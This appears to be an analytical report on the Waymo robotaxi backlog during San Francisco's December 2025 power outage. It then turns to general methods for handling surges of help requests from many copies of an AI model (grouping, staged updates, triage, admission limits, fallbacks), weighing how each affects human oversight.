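Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can cross without help, but sometimes it first asks a remote agent to confirm that crossing is safe, then waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the outage, that it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

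A vehicle's design determines what it does when nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that an Aurora truck would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the same senator that its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But its account of December 20 mentions no such fallback when an answer is only late, and the cars stayed at the intersection.

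According to the same letter, late answers are unusual. Agents answer in seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

### Timeline

The times in the table are approximate.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic | SFMTA |
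| 3 PM | Waymo begins to return cars to depots because some of its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 3 PM | City dispatchers begin to call Waymo's hotline for emergency responders | SFMTA |
| 5 PM | Requests from cars rise well above the usual volume and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:28 PM | City staff call the hotline about a car that is blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls about a car that is blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
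| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the most reports of robotaxis in the way | SFMTA |

Five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. Waymo gives no reason for the delay. The sun set shortly before 5 PM that day, so darkness and heavier evening traffic may have made the intersections harder to judge. The outage still gave far more warning than a batch of requests that arrives within a minute. On-call staff who needed two or three hours to start could have been at work by 5 PM if Waymo had called them at noon. However, cars were still crossing dark signals normally at noon, so the number of requests alone would not have justified calling in staff.

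The city recorded some trouble earlier in the afternoon, but late answers didn't necessarily cause it. The fire department reports that robotaxis have interfered with its operations multiple times, and the car at the substation may simply have been unable to handle an emergency scene.

After Waymo suspended the service, empty cars still on the streets had to park or cross dark signals to reach a depot. Waymo directed them to pull over, then returned them to depots in waves. Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon (Fortune, 2025), except in areas that still had no power.

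### What the published counts measure

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 PM |
| Over 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed on December 20 |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or longer in the outage area between noon and 11 PM |
| 42 | Separate robotaxi incidents in the city's records between 2 PM and midnight |

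Some reports give the number of long stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, and they made an average of 1.9 long stops each. The filing doesn't give the number of different cars that stopped.

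More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve the others. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 such retrievals, or 3.9 percent of the stops. According to Waymo's filing, these include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

Dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. It adds that the total may include cars held up by erratic drivers, a congested merge or another stationary vehicle. The filing gives no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so the number of extra stops that day is unknown.

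The count also leaves out many late answers. It excludes a car that waited 90 seconds for an agent, even though that is far longer than the usual wait.

The city's count allows a better comparison with normal conditions because it includes the previous Saturday, when the city found only six incidents. The city counted each incident once, however many people called about it, and left out general complaints that named no location. The sevenfold rise still overstates the change if people were more likely to report a stopped car during the outage, and understates it if busy staff reported fewer of them.

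### Staffing and the missing request data

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The 70 are the agents on duty at one time, although KQED reports the figure as the total that Waymo employs. The figure dates from two months after the outage. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles in December, according to Cyprus Mail, but the number of agents on duty on the evening of the outage isn't public.

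In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a standard staffing method. It sets staffing levels using past requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. After each request, an agent returns to a general pool and takes the next one. Waymo also says that cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust staffing as the rate changes. If it has fewer agents as a result, a smaller team will have to handle the requests in a blackout that still causes every car to request help.

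Waymo keeps its request rates and ratio of agents to vehicles confidential, and it has not published how long cars waited for answers on December 20. Outsiders therefore cannot compute the correlation ρ between cars' requests or how many more agents Waymo needed.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the agents' workload. If each of the 7,000 crossings led to one request, half of these requests came within a single hour, and each took an agent 30 seconds, the offered load in that hour would have been 3,500 × 0.5 / 60, or about 29 agents. A pool of 70 could have handled that easily. At two minutes per request, the load would have been about 117 agents, and the queue would have grown quickly.

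These assumptions are invented, and the first is probably too high, but they show that the number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog by itself. Agents may have needed much longer than usual to judge a chaotic intersection. Cars may have sent repeated requests, or requests about obstacles as well as signals. The 70 agents also serve Waymo's other cities, and the software sends a request only to an agent with the right certification, so fewer than 70 may be available for a particular request.

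Two months before the outage, MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, had recommended that remote operations centers use staffing ratios that match technical needs, adapt to changing conditions and help prevent overload. An average of one agent for 43 vehicles can be ample on most days and still not meet this recommendation, because the average doesn't show how many more agents can join when conditions change.

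### The queue for emergency responders

Waymo also runs a hotline that police, firefighters and dispatchers can call when a car is in their way. Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

The calls lasted five minutes on average, and together they would have occupied one dispatcher for just over half of the five hours. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785.

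The ambulance in the timeline set out at 5:14 PM for a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area around the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire department unit there.

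According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers to hotline calls. A late answer to a car that was blocking an ambulance could in turn lead to a hotline call, so calls increased when Waymo had the least capacity to take them.

Thirty-one calls in five hours is a small workload. If each had taken ten minutes of work, they would have kept about one person busy. With Poisson arrivals and four people who did nothing but answer these calls, the Erlang C formula gives each caller a 2 percent chance of waiting. The real calls probably came in clusters, and dispatchers were not necessarily the only callers, so four people might not have been enough. Even so, the hotline needed only a handful of staff reserved for it, rather than a team large enough for every car.

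The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency center. Dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How waiting cars added to the congestion

Unlike a caller on hold, a waiting robotaxi blocks a lane or part of an intersection. Other drivers have to go around it at a junction where the traffic lights are out. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

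The delay can also spread from one robotaxi to another. Waymo lists waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the possible causes of its long stops, so one unanswered request could hold up several cars, some of which might then ask for help. The surge would then be partly a chain of requests, as in the Hawkes model, and not just a batch from one event. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved more than one robotaxi, which could be due to such a chain or to several cars reaching the same dark signal and hesitating independently.

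In seven of the 42 incidents, a Waymo car blocked a vehicle from Muni, the city's transit system, and one Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late. Transit controllers mentioned more cases than they recorded. SFMTA stresses that it can't fully separate the effects of stopped robotaxis from those of the outage, which would have disrupted traffic anyway.

### Disagreement over the cause

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and to a protocol that no longer suited the size of its fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company couldn't help so many robotaxis at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

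If Koopman means the start of the surge at about 5 PM, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes too late. An earlier suspension would have kept some cars and passengers out of the area without power, although those already there would still have needed to get through it.

It is also unclear why Waymo suspended service when it did. Its first account mentions the city's request that residents stay off the streets. Lightsource reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called one of Waymo's chief executives on Saturday and asked the company to remove the cars immediately. It adds that Waymo may have acted because of this request rather than on its own initiative.

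Early coverage pointed to lost connections as another possible cause of the long stops. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and warned of the danger when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Most long stops ended with the car driving on, which suggests late answers rather than a lasting loss of contact, but short interruptions could have contributed.

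Extra agents couldn't help if robotaxis lost all contact with them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that emergency plans should cover lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and city supervisors doubted that they could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told Axios that having agents closer would help. Waymo's product director told the March hearing that location had played no role in the outage. The company's figures support him on transmission time. A signal takes a median of 250 milliseconds to or from agents abroad and 150 milliseconds in the United States, a difference too small to explain stops of two minutes. The figures don't show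 whether agents with local knowledge would have answered faster or better.

Waymo called the outage a novel challenge and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. The city disagrees, arguing that power failures and earthquakes are certain to happen and that the June hotline failure was an earlier sign of trouble. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and data on the number, duration and location of stops.

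The newsvendor calculation helps explain why a company might not prepare enough for such a day. A rare surge hardly changes the best number of permanent staff, even when the company counts everyone's losses from a shortage. In this outage, much of the loss fell on ambulance patients, bus passengers and city employees. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore spend too little on both permanent staff and emergency plans.

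### What Waymo has changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that all cars treat the signals there as failed and send fewer requests.

At the March hearing, Waymo's program manager for incident response said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added. SFCTA reports more training for hotline staff and a system that ranks operational problems by priority. Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when its capacity would increase. City departments also asked Waymo to feed their messages about areas to avoid directly into its software, but its representative would not commit to that during the hearing.

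The alert and the regional marking both address the cause of this surge, and they might not help in a surge with another cause, such as smoke or floodwater. The benefit of the added staff is hard to judge without numbers, particularly because the fleet has kept growing. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives a later total of more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities.

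### Rules on hotlines and remote assistance

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to provide a phone line by July 1, 2026, on which emergency responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call was more than 100 times that limit. The law sets no time limit for answering the cars' requests for help, so a company could comply by dedicating a few staff to the phone line while hundreds of cars waited.

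In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of responsiveness, according to Cyprus Mail. Cummings told the newspaper that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found no federal standards for remote assistance. All seven companies Markey questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help vehicles. Without that information, regulators would struggle to check whether a company has enough staff for an ordinary day, let alone a surge. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) reports that California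 will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles. Such fines would make companies pay for some of the harm that a backlog causes others.

### Later stoppages and other operators

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, this time because their batteries ran out. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars had been idling in holiday gridlock and that they blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent can't recharge a battery, so the bottleneck in such a case is more likely to be the crews who retrieve the cars.

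On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo car blocking a flooded intersection near the Panhandle and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused its service at about 11 AM. The stopped cars again shared a cause and may have asked for help, but neither CBS News nor Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions slow answers or a backlog of requests. Of these three stoppages, only the one in December 2025 has a documented backlog.

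The following week, Waymo suspended Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the suspension began at 4 AM on November 23, after several days of talks with the city. Parked cars send no requests about flooded streets, but passengers lose the service even if the storm turns out to be mild.

Comparisons with other companies are difficult. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the December outage had left his company's robotaxis "unaffected", according to another Fortune article (2025). But Tesla's ride service in San Francisco had a human driver in every car, as Legal Insurrection's *Waymo Robotaxis Stall and Snarl San Francisco Traffic After Massive Blackout* (2025) points out, so its cars could cross a dark signal without remote help.

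Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs cars without drivers. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, activates more staff, transfers work to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

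## Reducing a surge before it reaches people

When its remote staff are busy, Zoox can offer fewer robotaxis, so that fewer cars need help. A company can also reduce a surge without adding staff by answering many requests with one decision, catching a faulty update before every copy has it, helping the most urgent copies first, or changing what a copy does while it waits. But these measures can keep questions from people who should have seen them.

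### One answer for many requests

If thousands of copies ask the same question, staff can answer it once. Software groups the requests by cause, for example by comparing the web page, the error message and the wording of the question. A person then decides what to do about each cause, and the software sends that decision to every copy in the group. Copies that meet the situation later also need the answer, or they will ask again.

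Suppose 3,000 requests have 30 causes, and each decision takes five minutes. Answering the requests one at a time takes 250 staff hours, while making one decision per cause takes two and a half. If a person also spends ten seconds confirming that each request belongs in its group, that adds 8.3 hours, for a total of just under 11. If confirming a request's cause took as long as answering it, grouping would save no time.

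The time saved depends on the number of causes. If 2,400 of the requests share one cause and each of the other 600 has its own, staff make 601 decisions, which take 50 hours.

Requests that look alike can need different answers. In the earlier order-form example, most copies may need the same value, but copies ordering for another country may need a different one. If the software puts 2 percent of the 3,000 requests in the wrong group, 60 copies receive the answer to a different question and act on it as if a person had approved it.

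A wrong answer can also reach the whole group. The next table assumes that each staff decision has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong and that the 30 groups are equal in size.

| Result | One at a time | 30 groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies with a wrong answer | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 12 | 119 |
| Chance that no copy gets a wrong answer | practically 0 | 21 percent |
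| Chance that 300 or more copies get one | practically 0 | 19 percent |

Grouping leaves the average number of wrong answers unchanged but makes very good and very bad days more common. Staff can use some of the time they save to lower the error rate. Even if they spent half an hour on each of the 30 decisions, the total would be about 23 hours, less than a tenth of the original 250. They could also send each answer to five copies first and to the rest only if those five finish their tasks correctly.

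### Outage announcements and alarm systems

Electricity companies have long given many customers the same answer at once. After Storm Arwen cut power in parts of Britain, research for the energy regulator Ofgem (2022) found that customers mainly wanted to know when their power would return. One announcement can answer that question for everyone on the same damaged line.

Companies that sell notification systems report large reductions in calls. Convey's *How proactive communication reduced call center volume by 57%* (2026) gives that figure for planned power shutoffs at a US utility with more than five million customers. KUBRA's *7 effective strategies to reduce call center volume for utilities* reports 18 percent fewer calls during outages at a client that sent 77 percent more outage messages. Both companies benefit from reporting large reductions, and outages differ so much in size and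 length that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead.

The shared answer also has to be accurate and kept up to date. Customers told Ofgem's researchers that the restoration times were often inaccurate, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Issues Report on Pittsburgh Area Storm Event* (2026) found that utilities still struggle to give reliable times in complex storms. If a company tells all copies to treat a service as unavailable, someone has to withdraw the instruction when the service returns.

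Emergency lines must not turn away a caller with a different problem. Who's On The Move's *Charleston County 911 enhances response efficiency with new call triage system* describes a system the county has been testing since April 2026 for road accidents only. A call taker answers the first call as usual. If more calls come from within half a mile over ten minutes, an automated voice asks each caller to confirm that they are reporting an accident in that area, then tells them that help is on the way. Callers with new information can stay on the line to speak to a person.

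Two separate crashes on the same stretch of road would pass the location test and the confirmation, so the last option is essential. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a broader version for disasters. Callers inside a marked zone hear a recording with safety and evacuation instructions, while callers outside it reach live staff. Someone inside the zone who is having a heart attack needs a way to bypass the recording. Similarly, a copy that receives a shared answer should be able to report that its case is different.

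Industrial control rooms face a similar problem when one fault sets off many alarms. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system*, a 2022 concept for paper mills, lists grouping alarms and finding the root cause among the remedies. It adds that operators sometimes have no use for half of the alarms. *OperAItor* (2026), which applies language-model agents to chemical plants, also recommends responding to the underlying condition rather than to each alarm separately.

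The largest reported reduction was at a Romanian refinery, which went from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000. Emerson, which makes control systems, reports that the refinery did this mainly through a simpler step, eliminating alarms that were a nuisance or required no action. Hills, in a university dissertation, found a potential reduction of 30 percent from suppressing selected alarms.

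Emerson also states that the refinery's new rate, about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes, is within recommended limits. But Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* cites an industry guideline, EEMUA 191, of at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The new rate exceeded that guideline even after a reduction of more than 95 percent.

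Some repeated requests come from a single copy. If a copy asks for help whenever its confidence is below 75 percent, and its confidence moves between 74 and 76 percent, it could ask, cancel and ask again. In *OperAItor*, a high-level alarm starts when a measurement reaches its limit but clears only when the measurement has fallen some distance below it, so small fluctuations don't keep setting it off. Similarly, the copy could treat its question as settled only when its confidence rose above, say, 80 percent.

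### Releasing updates in stages

A company can limit the surge from a faulty update by giving it to a few copies first. If those copies ask for help more often than the others, the company withdraws the update before the rest receive it.

The earlier update raised each copy's chance of asking in a half-hour from 1 to 1.5 percent, and the company has to collect enough requests to tell this increase from random variation. If the old version would produce 61 requests on average over some period, the new one would produce about 91. An alert set at 80 requests would go off about one time in 100 with the old version and catch the real increase about nine times in ten. A team that checks the count every half-hour needs a somewhat higher limit, because each check could set off a false alarm.

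The table shows how long this takes for 10,000 copies. The load includes requests from copies that still have the old version. The last column applies if the company needs two more hours to withdraw the update.

| Copies with the update | Time to detect the increase | Total load meanwhile | Extra requests by detection | Extra requests by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 percent) | 30 hours | 100.5 | 30 | 32 |
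| 1,000 (10 percent) | 3 hours | 105 | 30 | 50 |
| 10,000 (all) | 18 minutes | 150 | 30 | 230 |

Detection takes the same number of requests at every stage, so the same number of extra requests reach staff before the alert, however small the stage is. A smaller stage spreads those requests over a longer time and limits how many more arrive between the alert and the withdrawal. A team of 119 can handle a load of 100.5 or 105 but falls behind at 150.

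Staging also provides a comparison group. If requests rise because it is a busy day, they rise for both versions, so the company can see that the update isn't responsible. In the 10 percent stage, comparing the two groups adds less than 20 minutes to the detection time. After a full release, no copies of the old version are left to compare against.

The first copies to get the update should be a random sample of the fleet, but a small sample can miss rare kinds of work. Suppose the update causes trouble only for the 50 copies that process insurance claims. A random 1 percent of the fleet has a 60 percent chance of including none of them, while a random 10 percent has about a 0.5 percent chance. A company could therefore start with 1 percent for a day, to limit the harm if the fault is severe, and then continue with 10 percent for several hours.

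Even a large stage won't reveal that an update changes the response to an event if that event doesn't occur during the test. In an earlier example, an update raised the chance of asking for help during a rare event from 10 to 40 percent. The company can look for such a change by replaying saved inputs from past events. With 25 replays and an alert at seven or more requests for help, it would catch this increase about 93 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 1 percent of the time.

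Staging does not reduce a surge caused by a shared outside event such as a power outage, which also affects copies running the old version. It can also delay the remedy if that remedy is an update every copy needs at once.

### Helping the most urgent copies first

Ranking can reduce the harm from a surge without reducing the number of requests. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive together and staff can answer 100 a minute. Each minute of delay does ten units of harm for each of 100 requests and one unit for each of the other 900. The table compares the total harm when staff answer the requests in different orders.

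| Order | Average wait, urgent requests | Average wait, all others | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 9,500 |
| The 100 urgent requests first | 0.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 5,450 |
| 500 requests marked urgent, including the 100 | 2.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 7,250 |

Correct ranking removes 43 percent of the harm, but only 24 percent is removed if the software marks five times as many requests urgent as it should. An error of this size is realistic. In the alarm system that Hills studied, the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the standard limit.

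In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested rules for choosing which robots to help first when the robots learn from human help. In simulation, 100 robots shared ten supervisors on tasks such as walking or turning a cube in a mechanical hand. At each step, software scored every robot and sent free supervisors to those with the highest scores. The best rule put stuck robots first, then those most uncertain about what to do, then those most likely to get stuck. Under this rule, the robots completed up to 8.8 times as many tasks per unit of supervisor time as under the alternatives.

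The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs, not people. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the same rule won by only a small margin. Hoque and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a person may choose any of several equally good moves. A robot that learns from such choices becomes uncertain which move to make, even though any of them would work well. A copy of a language model could similarly waste a person's time by asking them to choose between options that would all work.

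Helping stuck robots first wasn't always best. At the start of each run, the rule left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could teach the others. In the cube task, restarting robots that had dropped the cube mostly let them drop it again.

Hoque and colleagues also assume that the robots are independent, but stopped robotaxis can block each other. If one car is blocking nine others, none of the ten can move until staff answer the first car's request, which frees them all. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made delays during the San Francisco outage longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

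### Limiting which requests join the queue

When a surge is too large, a company can keep some requests out of the queue and let the copies manage without help. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this choice for social media posts. An AI model decides whether each post stays online and whether a person should also review it. Many platforms send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits, regardless of how busy the reviewers are.

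Lykouris and Weng instead compare the benefit of a review with the delay it causes for others. The benefit is the harm that the AI model's decision would otherwise do, on average, for as long as people view the post. The length of the queue represents the delay. The model sends a post for review only if

weight × expected harm without a review ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The weight sets how much queueing the platform accepts to avoid harm. As the queue grows, only posts with a larger benefit can join, so the queue has a maximum length.

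The simulation included two types of post, one usually harmless and the other close to the borderline. Under the simulated distributions, a missing review causes about 0.08 units of harm per period for the first type and 0.35 for the second. The rule therefore lets the queue of borderline posts grow about four times as long as the queue of usually harmless ones. On average, 0.6 posts arrived per period, but reviewers could finish only 0.45 per period most of the time and 0.1 during regular shortages.

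The rule performed almost as well as a benchmark that used the available reviewers optimally. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to each period's arrival rate and number of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng proved that the rule's extra harm grows no faster than the square root of the time that posts stay in view, while the extra harm from using only AI or reviewing everything can grow in proportion to that time.

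Limiting how many requests join the queue depends on an acceptable fallback for the rest, such as the AI model keeping or removing a post by itself. Suppose the weighted harm is 200 and 3,000 similar requests arrive together from copies of the model that need a missing account number. About 200 join the queue. The other 2,800 can't safely guess the number, so they need something else to do. If the company groups the requests first, it may not have to exclude any.

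### What a copy does while it waits

A waiting copy can stop, continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or withdraw to a safe state.

| Choice | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody depends on the task, such as a draft report | The copy is holding a traffic lane, a locked file or a customer's payment |
| Continue with safe parts | Other steps don't depend on the answer | The answer makes the finished steps useless |
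| Withdraw | The copy can undo its work or park | Undoing half the work does more harm than finishing it |

A backlog can do almost no harm if copies keep working while they wait for answers. If the longest wait is ten minutes and a copy has 15 minutes of other work, the wait doesn't delay the task. Copies should therefore ask as soon as they can foresee a question, rather than when they reach the step that needs the answer.

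The Waymo cars that stopped to wait for answers in San Francisco added to the congestion, and emergency staff had to move at least two of them by hand. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a state of minimal risk from one that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He says the second kind arguably belongs at a lower level of automation, level 3 instead of 4.

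Continuing can be just as dangerous. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failures in the July 1994 accident attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down. In the *OperAItor* plant, an unresolved problem first raises an alarm, then activates automatic protection and finally stops the plant. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't cancel the protection, so the plant can reach a safe state without an answer.

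A simple calculation can show when to withdraw. If waiting does harm at a steady rate, withdrawing is better when

expected wait > cost of withdrawing / harm per minute of waiting

Suppose a car that blocks a lane does one unit of harm a minute, and pulling over does three units because the passenger arrives late. The car should wait if an answer will take 20 seconds but pull over if it will take ten minutes. The company can send the current waiting time to every car. If nobody can predict the wait, the car can wait three minutes and then pull over. The total harm is then at most twice what the best choice in hindsight would have caused.

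If thousands of copies follow the same rule, they may all withdraw at once. Hundreds of cars would then look for parking on the same few streets, and copies that try again after exactly ten minutes would create a second surge. If 3,000 copies instead try again at random times over an hour, they make about 50 requests a minute.

### Whether fewer requests mean less oversight

The easiest way to reduce requests is to let copies act with less confidence, but this removes necessary questions along with redundant ones. Suppose copies ask for help when their confidence is below 75 percent, and 100 requests have confidence levels spread evenly between 50 and 75 percent. Lowering the limit to 65 percent removes 40 requests. If the estimates are accurate, the copies act wrongly in 12 of those cases. If one error is as bad as four questions, the change avoids 40 questions but causes errors as bad as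 48.

During a surge, each question also delays others. If that delay adds half the cost of a question, removing the 40 requests saves 60 and the change becomes worthwhile. But if the copies are overconfident by ten percentage points, they make 16 errors, which cost 64, and the change is harmful again. The company would rely most on the copies' confidence during an unusual event, when that confidence is least tested.

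However, sending people more requests does not always increase oversight. In the Milford Haven accident, too many alarms made the operators respond less effectively. According to Honeywell (2005), the EEMUA guideline allows up to ten alarms per ten minutes after a disturbance, and two modeling analyses suggest that this is about what people can handle. Users of Claude Code approved more than nine in ten permission prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether they read them.

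Defenders of grouping can reply that it removes repetition while a person still makes every decision. This is convincing when the requests really are the same, because someone who considers one question for half an hour probably exercises more control than 50 people who rush through 3,000 copies of it.

The reply is weaker when software determines which requests are the same, because the person sees only the group. Spot checks provide limited help. Checking 20 random requests in each of the 30 groups takes 100 minutes at ten seconds each. This has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one misplaced request in a group where 20 percent don't belong, but only a 33 percent chance where 2 percent don't belong. And if the grouping software runs on the same model as the copies, it may miss the same difference they missed.

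The reply doesn't cover measures that prevent requests altogether, such as Waymo's marking of blacked-out regions. A person makes one decision about the region, and nobody checks the individual intersections where a car would otherwise have sent a request.

Limiting admission can also leave a whole type of case without review. Lykouris and Weng simulated a version of their rule that had to learn from reviews how harmful each type of post was. Posts of one type were equally likely to be harmful or harmless and stayed in view for a long time. Posts of the other type were harmful 95 percent of the time but stayed in view only a tenth as long. The first type always had the longer queue, so reviewers never saw a post of the second type, and the AI model kept misjudging it.

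One solution is to reserve a single place in the queue for a post of a type that the AI model can't yet assess reliably, and to have reviewers take that post first. A company could do the same for requests that its software would otherwise group or exclude.

To check whether such safeguards work, a company could add test requests with known answers to its groups, including some that need a different answer from the rest of their group, and measure how often staff notice the exceptions. Counting requests won't show this. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* points out that most alarm standards measure the load on operators, and only a few consider how operators respond.
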